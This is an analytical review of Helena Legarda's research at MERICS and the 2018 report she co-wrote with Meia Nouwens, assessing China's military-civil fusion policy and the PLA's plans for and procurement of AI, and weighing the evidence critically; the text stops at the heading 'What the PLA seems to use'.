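# Helena Legarda on Chinese military uses of AI and emerging technology

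## Helena Legarda's work and the 2018 report

Helena Legarda studies China's defence and foreign policy and heads the Foreign Relations program at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a research institute in Berlin. Some of her work examines how China turns civilian technology, some of it European, into equipment for the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The PLA comprises all of China's armed forces, including the navy and air force, and answers to the Communist Party. Legarda's fullest treatment of the subject is *Emerging technology dominance* (Nouwens and Legarda, 2018), a report on six technologies, including artificial intelligence. She wrote it with Meia Nouwens of the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London.

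Legarda has a BA in Chinese Studies from Oxford and a master's in public policy from the Harvard Kennedy School, and studied Chinese at Peking University. Before joining MERICS, she worked in Beijing at the EU's Delegation to China (in effect its embassy) and at China Policy, a research and advisory firm, according to her MERICS profile, *Helena Legarda*. She was publishing at MERICS by July 2017, and her title has changed several times since. She signed as an analyst in 2020, an undated China Observers biography lists her as a research coordinator, and an older MERICS page lists her as lead analyst. She was Head of Program by April 2026, according to her speaker biography for the Delphi Economic Forum, *Helena Legarda*.

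### MERICS, the IISS and the Chinese sanctions

Stiftung Mercator, a private foundation in Essen, set up MERICS in 2013 and has been its main funder. MERICS also receives public money for specific projects. The German research ministry funds its China Tech Observatory, a three-year study of Chinese technology, as Junusova, Arcesati and Hmaidi note in *Orbital Geopolitics* (2026). CORDIS, the EU's register of the research it funds, lists MERICS publications among the results of an EU research project, including one that Legarda co-wrote. Some of the governments that MERICS advises therefore also fund it, which is ordinary for a European think tank but relevant when reading its recommendations to them.

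The IISS is older, founded in 1958, and specialises in military affairs. Its researchers count the world's forces and weapons every year in *The Military Balance*. The two institutes ran a joint China Security Project, which Legarda led at MERICS. The project also produced work on subjects other than technology, such as Nouwens and Legarda's *Guarding the Silk Road* (2018), an article on Chinese security firms abroad.

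On 22 March 2021 the EU sanctioned four Chinese officials and a security agency over the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. China's foreign ministry responded the same day by accusing ten Europeans and four organisations, including MERICS, of spreading lies about China and sanctioning them. The ministry barred the listed people and their families from mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao, and restricted business with China for them and for connected institutions. The sanctions came more than two years after the 2018 report, so they could not have influenced it. They are relevant to the later work because analysts whose employer is under Chinese sanctions have fewer chances to talk to Chinese officers and engineers, and presumably rely more on documents.

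### What Legarda has published, and how much of it concerns AI

Most of what Legarda has signed on military matters is about China's conduct abroad, with technology as one item among many. The main pieces, by date and kind:

- July 2017, report. Huotari, Gaspers and colleagues (2017), in *China's Emergence as a Global Security Actor*, proposed strategies for Europe. Legarda was the fourth of five authors.
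- August 2018, report. Legarda and Nouwens (2018), in *Guardians of the Belt and Road*, examined the Chinese private security companies that follow Chinese investment overseas.
- December 2018, report. This is *Emerging technology dominance*, with Nouwens as first author and the IISS as publisher.
- 2020, tracker. Legarda alone signed two issues of a half-yearly digest of Chinese military news, which MERICS published under its own name: Legarda (2020), in *China Global Security Tracker* No. 6, and Legarda (2020), in *China Global Security Tracker* No. 7.
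- 2021, tracker. MERICS renamed the series, and Legarda signed the first two issues. The lead article in Legarda (2021), in *China Security and Risk Tracker* No. 1, was on China's diplomacy, and in Legarda (2021), in *China Security and Risk Tracker* No. 2, on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.
- 2024, tracker, interview and comment. Three pieces on MERICS's *Indo-Pacific* page deal with maritime security: a July tracker with five co-authors and an August podcast, both on the South China Sea, and a September comment on the German navy in the Taiwan Strait.
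- 2025, tracker and interview. Legarda and Drinhausen (2025), in *China Security and Risk Tracker* No. 6, analysed China's first white paper on national security, and the two discussed it on the MERICS podcast.

Very little of this work concerns AI. In the two trackers from 2020, Legarda covered the stealth drone and the reportedly hypersonic missile shown at Beijing's parade of October 2019, Serbia's purchase of nine Chinese armed drones, the Beidou satellites that give China its own alternative to GPS, and several hacking campaigns. She did not mention AI in either issue. In the 2018 report, the section on AI takes up little more than a page out of 28, and only its closing passage, about 150 words, deals with the armed forces. AI also comes up in the sections on automated systems and robotics, since both technologies depend on it.

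Responses to China's July 2019 defence white paper show the difference in emphasis. The white paper said that war was moving towards "informatized" forms and that "intelligentized warfare is on the horizon". Informatized warfare is the PLA's term for war fought with networked sensors, communications and precision weapons. Intelligentized warfare is its term for a later stage, in which AI supports decisions and runs unmanned systems. The Diplomat's *Innovation in the New Era of Chinese Military Power* (2019) treated the statement about these forms of war as one of the white paper's significant conclusions. MERICS's unsigned comment *Presenting China as a responsible power* (2019) did not mention it and concentrated on Taiwan, criticism of the United States, and the party's insistence that the PLA is its own army. Legarda's summary in tracker No. 6 has the same emphasis as the MERICS comment.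 Neither reading is wrong, because they address different questions. Legarda usually asks what Beijing intends to do with its forces.

The term "intelligentization" has since become more important than it looked in 2019. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) call intelligentization a top priority of Xi Jinping, who leads both the party and its military commission. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, defines the term broadly as the use of AI "and other advanced technologies" for defence, which would cover nearly any modern weapons program. Nouwens and Legarda don't use the term in their 2018 report, writing instead of "intelligent operations".

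### The question and the thesis of the 2018 report

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Nouwens and Legarda take their definition from the EU's 2009 export-control regulation, which covers software as well as goods. A rocket that launches a weather satellite is a familiar example. Newer ones are harder for governments to police because AI, automation and network software are, as they put it, mainly civilian in their application and increasingly relevant to war.

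They asked whether China had gained a strategic advantage in such technologies and what the EU should do to strengthen its own innovation. They thought a serious public discussion of what China's rise as an innovator meant for Europe had yet to begin. Most writing at the time dealt with China and the United States, and with the export controls and investment rules that might protect the American lead.

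The six fields are space and satellites, cyber, quantum technology, AI, automated systems, and robotics. Nouwens and Legarda conclude that in most of them China is "either catching up to, or surpassing, European capabilities". They attribute this partly to the Chinese state, which can set targets, fund research and shelter its companies from foreign competition, and which draws civilian firms into military work under a policy they call civil–military integration (now usually called military-civil fusion). They also point to China's access to European knowledge through company takeovers, joint research, recruitment, exports and espionage. In Europe, they blame a "patchwork" of national rules that neither promotes nor protects the technologies well.

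They are more measured about the consequences than the word "dominance" in the title suggests. They expect limited effects on Europe in the short term, and say some of the technologies may prove too expensive, immature or unclear in purpose for the military to use soon. In the long term, they think Chinese dominance in these fields would substantially change the global strategic balance. But they deny that this is a technological race or a zero-sum game, and they want Europe to continue doing research with China outside the sensitive areas.

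The thesis is weakest in its comparison of China with Europe. Showing that one side is catching up with the other requires measuring both, and Nouwens and Legarda offer few such measures. They devote about seven pages to Chinese progress, field by field, while the European chapter is mostly about policy and how technology leaves Europe. They make some direct comparisons, for instance in drones, where Chinese makers had taken the lower end of the world market while Europeans bought American ones. On AI, they compare China's national strategy with France's and find the French one vague. That may well be right, but a country with a vague plan can still have good laboratories. They neither apply a common measure across the six fields nor rank them, so a reader cannot tell how far behind China had been in robotics, for example, or how fast the gap was closing.

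### How Nouwens and Legarda worked

The report has no chapter on method, but its 108 endnotes make its sources fairly clear. For policy, the two authors used Chinese official texts: five-year plans, ministry action plans, the cybersecurity and intelligence laws, and a plan for civil–military science projects issued jointly by the State Council and the party's Central Military Commission. For events, they relied on Chinese state media and Western newspapers and news agencies. For assessments, they used studies by think tanks and a US congressional commission, along with the Pentagon's annual report on China. They cite no interviews of their own.

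The 2018 report's passage on military AI relies entirely on English-language sources: a RAND study, a single article by the American journalist Bill Gertz cited from two outlets, an item from the news site Axios and a Reuters dispatch. Gertz's article is the source for the two Chinese strategists whose idea of "brain supremacy" Nouwens and Legarda quote. Almost every verb in the passage is in the future tense or preceded by "aims to". The passage is usable, though second-hand, evidence of what Chinese strategists wanted in 2018, but it contains no case of the PLA using AI.

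The 2018 report also wrongly dates the Chinese leadership's presentation of the 13th Five-Year Plan to the 2012 party congress. The plan covered 2016 to 2020, and China's legislature adopted it in March 2016. The error doesn't affect the report's argument.

Open sources of this kind are good for establishing aims, money and institutions. A government that wants thousands of local officials and companies to pursue a goal has to publish it, usually with a number and a deadline. New laboratories open with ceremonies, and takeovers of listed European companies produce filings. Open sources also cover some hardware. Each of the report's six field sections ends with questions for readers to follow, and one was when Beidou would cover the whole world. Less than two years later, Legarda reported in her tracker that the last satellite had gone up on 23 June 2020. Open sources may not answer another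 of the questions, whether China would have a quantum radar able to detect stealth aircraft before the United States did, because neither government would have much reason to announce it.

Published aims are also biased because they are meant to encourage. A ministry's target for 2030 is a guide to where subsidies will go, but it is little evidence that engineers can meet it, and local governments competing for those subsidies have a strong incentive to report success. Nouwens and Legarda allow for this in places. They write that the extent of Chinese progress in cyber is unclear because the field is secretive and attacks are hard to trace to the attacker. They also warn against overstating China's advances in quantum technology, since no one had yet used it in military operations, and admit that verifiable information about the PLA's part in the research is sparse. They give no such warning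 in the section on AI, where it would have been equally appropriate.

The method cannot show whether a system works in combat, because China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. The deadliest clash in Legarda's two trackers from 2020 was with Indian troops at Galwan that June. The two armies fought with sticks and clubs, and twenty Indian soldiers were killed. Exported drones are a partial exception, because buyers such as Nigeria have flown them in combat, but those are mostly older models operated by foreign militaries.

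Later research has used sources closer to the military users of AI than a national plan is. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, in which military buyers describe the AI systems they want suppliers to build. These requests are far more specific than a national plan, but they are still evidence of what Probasco and colleagues call "priorities and ambitions" and do not prove that anyone delivered a working product. In *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2025), which she wrote alone, Nouwens similarly judges that it is not possible to measure accurately how far AI has entered the PLA's current forces.

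## Military-civil fusion: how civilian technology is meant to reach the army

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of joining civilian and military research, industry and talent so that each side can use the other's advances. Weinstein (2021) explains in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* that the policy runs in two directions. *Mincanjun*, roughly "civilians taking part in military work", brings private companies and civilian laboratories into defence, while *junzhuanmin*, "military to civilian", puts defence technology on the market. In 2018 the industry ministry advertised 150 cases of *junzhuanmin*, including a chemical-accident rescue vehicle from a subsidiary of a state shipbuilder.

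The first paper of the joint MERICS and IISS project, also by Nouwens and Legarda, was about *junzhuanmin*. In 2017 China declassified 2,346 defence patents, mainly for air, space and missile technology, some dating from the late 1980s. According to the paper's published notice, *What does China's declassification of patents reveal about its defence strategy?* (2018), Nouwens and Legarda examined who owned the patents, how old they were and whether they were still valid, to find out whether the release could draw civilian companies into defence.

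Fusion differs from ordinary defence contracting in how early the state gets involved. When an army orders lorries under an ordinary contract, the manufacturer still decides what research it does. Under fusion, the state also tries to shape which companies may bid, which laboratories they can use and what scientists work on before any order is placed. A 2017 plan that Weinstein cites would gradually bring defence laboratories and equipment into a single national research system. Fusion is narrower than industrial policy. A subsidy for robot makers is industrial policy whether or not the army uses the robots, but it is part of fusion only if there is some channel for the results to reach the PLA.

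American officials have also tended to confuse fusion with technology theft. President Trump's May 2020 order on visas for Chinese students defined it as actions "to acquire and divert foreign technologies". In *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security in Washington, Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai object that this describes technology transfer in general. Fusion is mainly an attempt to fix a problem inside China, where state-owned defence companies had for decades worked separately from the much livelier commercial economy.

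### The tools

Nouwens and Legarda describe a top-down process in which the party draws up plans for chosen sectors, and national and local governments set numerical targets for them. Under Made in China 2025, the main industrial plan of the time, Chinese-made industrial robots were to make up half of the domestic market by 2020 and 70% by 2025.

Nouwens and Legarda report that the central government had announced 1.7 trillion renminbi (about $250 billion) since 2014 for strategic sectors and for acquiring foreign technology and expertise. They credit the figure to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional body, but their endnote cites a 2016 MERICS report. The figure is a total of announcements across many industries, so it is a poor guide to how much the state spent, and a worse one to how much of that served the armed forces. Local governments added their own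 support, including about $6 billion that at least 21 cities and five provinces pledged for robotics.

The state also favours selected companies, its "national champions". Baidu and Tencent get capital on good terms from state banks and investment funds. Public buyers prefer domestic products, and technical standards specific to China make it expensive for foreign firms to enter the market. In some fields, such as cloud computing, they can enter only through a joint venture.

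A country without an army could do all of this. In their table of China's "innovation toolbox", Nouwens and Legarda list civil–military integration as one item out of eleven, and most of the chapter is about the other ten. The tools that belong to fusion proper are fewer. The government lowered the barriers to private companies that wanted defence work. The Strategic Support Force, which then ran the PLA's space and cyber operations, signed agreements with universities and software companies. The party placed committees in more than 35 large technology firms to keep their objectives in line with its own. (Party committees are common in Chinese companies of all kinds, so having one is not a sign of military work.)

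In 2017 the party also set up a central commission to oversee fusion. Xi Jinping was its first director, and every province then got its own commission, as Martinson recounts in *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2026). In December 2017, 360 Enterprise Security Group, China's largest cyber security company, opened a centre in Mianyang, under the central commission's authority, to build cyber defences for military use. This example comes closest in the 2018 report to the intended mechanism, because a party body oversees the work, a private company supplies the engineers, and the armed forces are the customer.

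Kania and Laskai count more than 35 investment funds created for military-civil fusion since 2015, with an expected total of 447 billion renminbi, about a quarter of the sum that Nouwens and Legarda give for strategic sectors. Kania and Laskai don't put much trust in this total, because some funds seem not to spend all they raise and some may claim to have raised more than they did. It is also unclear whether part of the money returns to the state-owned defence industry, which would reinforce the bottleneck that fusion is supposed to remove.

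### The drone swarm of 2017

The 2018 report's clearest example of a state company working with a private one is a drone swarm. In 2017 the China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defence electronics group, launched what Nouwens and Legarda call the world's largest swarm of fixed-wing drones, using commercial models from a private company, Skywalker Technology. Nouwens and Legarda describe the case in one sentence and cite one article, from the defence publisher Jane's.

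Commercial drones appealed to CETC because a swarm needs many aircraft that are cheap enough to lose. China made about 70% of the world's commercial drones, so civilian customers had already paid for the factories and much of the engineering. CETC did not have to design an airframe and could presumably concentrate on getting a large number of drones to fly together. If fusion always worked this way, the PLA would benefit from a huge consumer industry at very little cost.

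However, CETC may simply have bought finished drones from Skywalker. Nouwens and Legarda don't mention any defence licence, shared laboratory or joint design work, and they don't say whether Skywalker ever sold anything to the PLA itself. On the definition above, buying a product that a company already sells is closer to contracting than to fusion. The flight was also a demonstration, and a record for the number of drones in the air is little evidence of how they would behave once an enemy started jamming their radio links.

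At China's 2018 air show, in a hall devoted to civil–military integration, the private company Guangdong Hongda Blasting exhibited a supersonic cruise missile, which Nouwens and Legarda consider a significant undertaking for a maker of basic ordnance. Weinstein reports that in 2019 the private firm Ziyan showed armed swarming drones that, according to the company, used AI to find and attack targets. Weinstein also cites the head of another drone company, Lingkong, who said that fusion had raised military demand and that defence companies were approaching him. These companies were describing their own products and business, but Kania and Laskai, who are sceptical about fusion as a whole, also name drones among the sectors where it has had some success.

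### Does one-party rule give China an advantage?

From these tools Nouwens and Legarda draw a strong conclusion, that China has a "clear advantage" in the pursuit of technological dominance. Their reasoning can be set out like this:

1. One-party rule allows Beijing to align the state, industry and universities behind a single goal.
2. A country whose institutions are aligned in this way innovates faster.
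3. China therefore has an advantage over Europe and the United States, where such alignment is difficult.

The evidence for alignment is mainly how companies behave. In their conclusion, Nouwens and Legarda write that all major Chinese industries and technology companies "have been quick to embrace" the strategy. They contrast this with Google, which, after its employees objected, pulled out of Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to interpret videos and images. But in their second chapter they write that bringing state-owned and private companies together in the defence sector "remains a challenge".

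Both statements can be true. A company that depends on official goodwill has good reason to embrace a strategy promptly, and it can do so by sending a vice president to a conference. Taking on defence work is slower and costs more. But if that is how the two statements fit together, the quick embrace is evidence of public loyalty, whereas the argument depends on companies putting their engineers to work on military problems.

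Few private technology companies seem to have taken on defence work by the time of the 2018 report. Kania and Laskai cite Chinese experts who estimated in 2019 that 2% of the country's private high-tech companies were involved in it, mainly in auxiliary roles. The estimate for 2010 was under 1%. Weinstein cites Chinese specialists who saw the licensing rules as one obstacle. A company had to maintain secrecy qualifications for three years before it could apply for the relevant licences, which is a long time for a start-up. Military procurement was also slow, and commercial customers often paid better.

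The licensing rules also worked against the policy of national champions. Companies with foreign investors, including investors from Hong Kong and Macao, could not get the necessary licences, and Kania and Laskai expected this to keep out many of China's leading technology firms. The state had helped build up companies whose worldwide ambitions made the military wary of them. Qihoo 360, the cyber security firm, gave up its American stock-market listing and relisted in China, apparently to prove its loyalty.

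Mike Pence and Mike Pompeo, vice president and secretary of state in Trump's first term, both said that Chinese law already obliged companies to share technology with the military, but Kania and Laskai found no such law. The legislature had a draft law on fusion by 2018, but it made little progress over the next two years. China's security and intelligence laws do impose broad duties to assist the state, and Nouwens and Legarda quote the intelligence law in connection with Huawei. But a duty to assist intelligence work is a poor basis for managing a supply chain. Kania and Laskai accept that the party can force a company to hand over a particular technology, with or without a law, but it can't easily force thousands of suppliers to collaborate well for years on complicated weapons. Companies stall even over simple demands, as the ride-hailing company Didi did when regulators asked for user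 data and it eventually gave them printouts.

The comparison with Google is weak too. Google kept looking for other Pentagon work, and Amazon and Microsoft competed for a Pentagon cloud computing contract. One company's withdrawal from one program doesn't show that the American system is badly aligned, and it shows nothing about Europe, the subject of the 2018 report.

The claim that alignment speeds up innovation has even less support. Nouwens and Legarda point to China's rapid progress, but that progress could have other causes. They attribute one important case, China's versions of American military drones, to corporate espionage and theft rather than directly to policies to promote innovation at home. Kania and Laskai add that the integrated circuit, GPS, the internet and stealth aircraft all came from cooperation between the US government and private industry, with no ruling party to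 direct it. They note that Chinese experts regard the United States as having the highest level of fusion.

One comparison suggests that one-party rule doesn't make it easy to move technology between the defence and commercial sectors. A 2019 Chinese analysis that Weinstein cites found that only 15% of technologies from defence science reached commercial use in China, against 50 to 60% in developed countries. This evidence isn't conclusive, because it covers only transfers from military to civilian use (*junzhuanmin*), and China's commercial sector has grown strong without much help from defence laboratories.

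### The case that fusion works anyway

Weinstein is aware of these weaknesses but argues that an undertaking of this size is better judged by signs of progress than by whether it is complete. According to the PLA's equipment department, more than 2,300 private companies had qualified for defence contracting by 2019, up from just over 500 in 2013. In October 2017 the department merged two of the four licences companies needed, which shortened the process by about six months. Weinstein adds that the official count is probably too low, because only some suppliers need a licence.

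This is a fair reply, and it shows a limit of the 2% estimate. An army doesn't need most of a country's technology companies, and a few hundred good suppliers of drones, software and sensors could matter more than tens of thousands of reluctant ones. Most American technology firms don't work for the Pentagon either. The growth in qualified companies is evidence that the barriers came down, although qualifying only gives a company permission to sell and doesn't show what it has sold.

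Two years after the paper with Laskai, Kania (2023), in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, told the same US commission that military-civil fusion was a "consequential component" of Beijing's plan to catch up with the United States and eventually surpass it. She thought it might have most effect in newer fields such as space, robotics and AI. Private firms plausibly find it easier to enter fields where state companies have no long-standing monopoly, and purchasing records partly support this. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* found that CETC and other traditional defence suppliers still led in military AI contracts, but that newer companies and universities played a "consequential role".

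Other assessments vary with the sector and the question. Lee (2025), in the US Marine Corps University journal article *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy*, concludes that fusion has accelerated the PLA's modernisation. That conclusion is uncertain because nobody knows how fast the PLA would have modernised on rising budgets and stolen designs alone. On semiconductors, *From Military Dominance to Military-Civil Fusion*, published by the Stockholm research institute ISDP, describes a national team of largely civilian firms under stronger defence steering, but treats it as uncertain whether they can overcome the industry's "chokepoint" problems.

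The "clear advantage" of 2018 therefore looks overstated. Kania and Laskai's wording, that China's system "may afford" it a structural advantage over the long term, fits the evidence better. Beijing can direct large sums at a problem for decades, and it already had a large civilian drone industry to draw on. Neither fact shows that party control makes companies and soldiers work together well.

### What became of the policy

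Around 2019 the Chinese leadership stopped talking about military-civil fusion. Martinson finds that Xi seems to have last used the term in public that year. It disappeared from the annual government work reports after 2019 and is absent from the five-year plans issued in March 2021 and on 13 March 2026. One could conclude that Beijing had dropped the policy to calm relations with Washington, which had begun to restrict visas and investment because of it.

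Martinson argues that this was "concealment, not change". The party's charter still listed fusion among its strategies after the 2022 revision, and Shandong province's fusion commission was still operating in 2025. Guangdong's 2021 plan had no substantial passage on fusion, but an appendix mentioned a separate, unpublished provincial plan for its "deep development". In Qingdao, a laboratory run jointly with the navy's submarine academy removed "military-civil fusion" from its name but continued its work, which includes fitting underwater gliders with acoustic sensors to hunt submarines.

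This is convincing evidence that the institutions survived, but weaker evidence of what they achieved, since an office can stay open without accomplishing much. Martinson also infers from the Guangdong appendix that a secret national plan almost certainly exists, which is likely but unconfirmed. His findings affect the method of the 2018 report, which relied heavily on official plans. Those plans were informative about fusion in 2018 because Beijing was still publicly promoting it. A researcher who repeated the exercise with the 2026 plan alone would find no trace of the policy.

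Concealment may not be the whole explanation, because a newer policy has taken over part of fusion's role. Cheung (2025), in *Back to the Future*, describes "National Strategic Integration", which aims at a deeply integrated civil-military system across many economic and technological fields. He calls it opaque and "still in its infancy". But the idea dates back to at least October 2017, when talk of fusion was at its height and Xi told the party congress that China should "build integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities". Weinstein cites analysts who treat almost the same phrase as the ultimate goal of fusion. So Beijing seems to have hidden a label that had become a liability while moving on to the larger project that fusion was always supposed to lead to.

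Washington still treats the policy as active. On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon updated its list of Chinese companies that it says support fusion, according to *Military-civil fusion*, a commentary page from the Washington think tank FDD. MERICS's *Europe's research dilemma*, a comment on scientific cooperation with China, describes fusion as "here to stay". Legarda does not appear to have published a signed reassessment of the policy since 2018. Her 2025 tracker with Drinhausen is about China's wider security doctrine.

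## What the Chinese military wants from AI, and how far it has come

In the third chapter of the 2018 report, Nouwens and Legarda describe the government's plans, the organisations involved and recent progress in each of six fields. They give no grades, so the last column of this table summarises judgements from across their text.

| Field | Evidence of progress by late 2018 | Nouwens and Legarda's judgement |
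|---|---|---|
| Space and satellites | Beidou navigation satellites; a weapon test in 2007 that destroyed a satellite | Maturing very fast; Beidou about to overtake Europe's Galileo |
| Cyber | Suspected theft of data from American and Australian defence contractors | Good at stealing information; by Chinese accounts, weaker than the US, especially in defence |
| Quantum technology | A Beijing–Shanghai communications line; the first quantum satellite | Important advances, but no military use yet |
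| AI | Nearly half of the world's start-up funding in 2017 | Well placed to reach its goals |
| Automated systems | 68 armed drones exported from 2008 to 2017, against 62 American ones | Strong in cheaper drones; the PLA had yet to use them in combat |
| Robotics | More than 6,500 companies by the end of 2017 | Growing fast, with Europe still ahead in engineering |

The middle column mixes different kinds of evidence. A satellite in orbit is a capability, but the number of robot companies may reflect little more than generous subsidies. Nouwens and Legarda also stretch the quantum evidence. In their next chapter, they write that China's advances in quantum computing seem unmatched worldwide, but their main examples are a communications line and a satellite (a joint project with Austrian physicists) rather than computers.

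### Goals, money and data

Nouwens and Legarda, citing a news story by the Australian broadcaster ABC, report that China aimed to overtake the West in AI by 2025 and lead the world by 2030, with AI and related industries worth 11 trillion renminbi ($1.6 trillion). In its July 2017 plan, China's State Council expected only some technologies and applications to reach a world-leading level by 2025, and it expected most of the 11 trillion renminbi to come from the related industries.

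China missed its first deadline as ABC describes it, since Probasco and colleagues still described the country in February 2026 as trailing the United States in the most advanced models. It probably met the State Council's version, because Probasco and colleagues also call China's AI capabilities world-class and name it as a leader in facial recognition.

Nouwens and Legarda thought China was well placed because of its money and data. Chinese companies received 48% of the world's AI start-up funding in 2017, a figure that apparently comes from China Daily, a state newspaper. Even if the figure is accurate, it covers only one year, and a few very large deals can shift a year's total. Investment is also weak evidence of what engineers built, and it doesn't show what the PLA received.

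On data, Nouwens and Legarda compare 1.4 billion mobile phone users in China with 427 million in the United States. The American figure is larger than the country's population, so these must be subscriptions rather than people. A bigger problem is that phone records do little to train a system that has to recognise a submarine. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles published in PLA-linked journals and media in 2024 and 2025, and found PLA researchers worried about a shortage of real-world data, particularly for underwater sensing and air combat. The PLA researchers' remedies include collecting more data, generating artificial data, and designing algorithms that need less. The "goldmine" that Nouwens and Legarda saw in Chinese data is useful for a shopping app or a network of police cameras, but the PLA has to produce much of the data it needs itself.

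### The planned uses and "brain supremacy"

Nouwens and Legarda list unmanned combat aircraft, drone swarms, missiles, cyberattacks, and monitoring and early-warning systems as military uses of AI, but they don't explain what AI would add to each. AI would mainly help a drone keep flying and searching after an enemy jams its radio link. Aircraft in a swarm could divide up targets among themselves without a pilot for each. Nouwens and Legarda mention a "fire-and-forget" mode for missiles, in which the launcher doesn't have to guide the missile after firing. Such missiles predate today's AI by decades, so AI would presumably improve them by helping them tell real targets from decoys. In early warning, software could sort through far more radar and satellite signals than human analysts can.

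All of this is meant to serve what the PLA calls system-of-systems warfare. The PLA sees a modern military as a network of sensors, command posts, communications and weapons. It believes it can defeat an enemy by paralysing that network, without having to sink every ship and shoot down every aircraft.

Two Chinese writers, Shen Shoulin and Zhang Guoning, take this reasoning further with the idea of "brain supremacy", the ability to disrupt or damage the enemy's thinking. Nouwens and Legarda quote them at second hand. Shen and Zhang expect brain supremacy to replace the older aim of controlling land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. The argument seems to be that ships and aircraft lose most of their value if false data, broken networks or propaganda leave their commanders unable to understand the situation. In this view, supremacy in the other domains then becomes meaningless.

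That last step is hard to accept. Confused commanders can recover, and the PLA has kept buying ships and missiles in great numbers, which it would have little reason to do if it fully believed the argument. The 2018 report also doesn't show that the PLA adopted the idea as doctrine.

The PLA's interest in cognitive warfare has lasted. *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report from August 2026, describes an article in the journal *China Military Science* by Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, head of the PLA's Army Engineering University. Zhu put cognitive warfare at the core of advanced combat power. PLA units have also tried to buy tools for it. Probasco and colleagues found many requests for systems that generate or detect deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio).

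### From informatized to intelligentized war

In 2020 Xi Jinping summarised the PLA's modernisation as mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. Wang and colleagues explain how each stage builds on the one before. Mechanization gives the PLA modern weapons in large numbers. Informatization connects those weapons and collects digital data from them. The weapons and sensors then produce more data than people can handle, so in the intelligentization stage AI manages the information, speeds up decisions and runs some of the weapons.

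Suppose a satellite photographs a warship at sea. In informatized war, a data link carries the picture to a command post within minutes. Analysts there identify the ship, staff officers compare the picture with radar reports, and a commander chooses a missile unit. In intelligentized war, software recognises the ship, matches it with the radar and radio signals, and recommends which unit should fire. Unmanned aircraft might already be on their way, having divided surveillance and jamming among themselves. The commander approves the plan, or perhaps only supervises it.

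In informatized warfare, the side that sees more and shares it faster has the advantage. The idea behind intelligentized warfare is that both sides can already see a great deal, so the advantage shifts to the side that understands it and acts first. PLA writers often explain this using the ideas of John Boyd, an American air force colonel who described combat as a repeated loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Zeng Haiqing, one of the generals Wang and colleagues cite, expects intelligent systems to shorten the loop enough to make "instant kills" possible.

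The concept quickly entered the PLA's teaching. According to Mayer's *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (2025), the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese National Defense University textbook, treats intelligentized warfare as the dominant form of future conflict. Legarda has written very little about this shift, and the 2018 report does not set out the stages.

### The white papers of 2019 and 2025

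China's defence white paper of July 2019 described intelligentized warfare as approaching and the weapons then under development as "long-range precision, intelligent, stealthy and unmanned" (Dasgupta 2019, *China Plans to Use New Tech Like AI To 'Win Wars'*). The government presented AI and cloud computing as essential to the military but conceded that China lagged behind other countries in military technology.

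How far to believe that concession depends on who it was written for. MERICS argued in an unsigned comment that Beijing had written the white paper mainly for foreigners and wanted to look like a responsible power, which would give it a reason to play down its strength. Sourabh Gupta, a senior fellow at a China-focused institute in Washington, told Dasgupta that the Chinese had played down their strength, but that the PLA was still clearly behind the leading Western forces.

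Johannes Heller, then at MERICS, held a view closer to the thesis of the 2018 report. He told Dasgupta that civil-military integration and Made in China 2025 were helping the PLA catch up quickly with foreign militaries or surpass them.

The white paper of May 2025 dealt with national security as a whole. It is based on comprehensive national security, a doctrine Xi introduced in 2014 that officials at every level have to study. Under the doctrine, many policy fields count as matters of state security, and officials are supposed to look for new dangers as well as respond to existing ones. Legarda and Drinhausen count 20 fields, with the security of the party and the political system at the top. Finance, food, AI and data have been added since 2022.

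Legarda and Drinhausen take these additions as a guide to what worries the leadership. On AI and data, they see a determination to become technologically self-reliant during the trade and technology conflict with the United States, and they expect Beijing to respond more harshly to anything it regards as a threat in these fields. Their reading is plausible. As an example of the new attitude, an unsigned part of the same tracker reports that the authorities had confiscated the passports of employees at DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies. But Legarda and Drinhausen write about AI as something the state wants to protect and control, and don't discuss how the PLA would fight with it.

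### What the PLA has tried to buy

The best evidence on that comes from purchasing. From more than 9,000 AI-related requests of 2023 and 2024, Probasco and colleagues picked out those to do with command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. The requests cover almost every use that Nouwens and Legarda listed in 2018:

- For drones, one buyer wanted to control more than 80 airborne craft at once, over distances of more than 200 miles.
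- For targeting, buyers wanted software to combine intelligence from several sources and match it to a target's location.
- In cyber operations, they asked for tools that find intruders, trace them to their origin and test encryption.
- For early warning, they wanted better detection of American ships and submarines, and also forecasts of social unrest and political tension drawn from news and social media.

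Most of the projects were small, with low budgets and deadlines often only three to six months away. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems. They interpret this as a sign that the PLA is experimenting, trying many things cheaply and expecting some to fail. That seems right, though the sample favours small projects because it leaves out classified purchases. Other researchers also can't easily check the individual requests, because they are no longer online and Probasco and colleagues don't cite them individually.

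Later requests involve the large language models behind modern chatbots. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe a unit that in August 2025 wanted a DeepSeek model to translate text, analyze flight paths and compare images. Another buyer wanted a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, whose export to China the United States restricts. McFaul and Bresnick write that the PLA "is deploying" such models, but requests can only show that it wants them. They acknowledge elsewhere that their documents don't support comprehensive claims about adoption.

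These purchases also show that the military is getting technology through military-civil fusion, since the models and many of the robots come from commercial companies. The 2018 report was right about where military AI would come from.

### What the PLA seems to use

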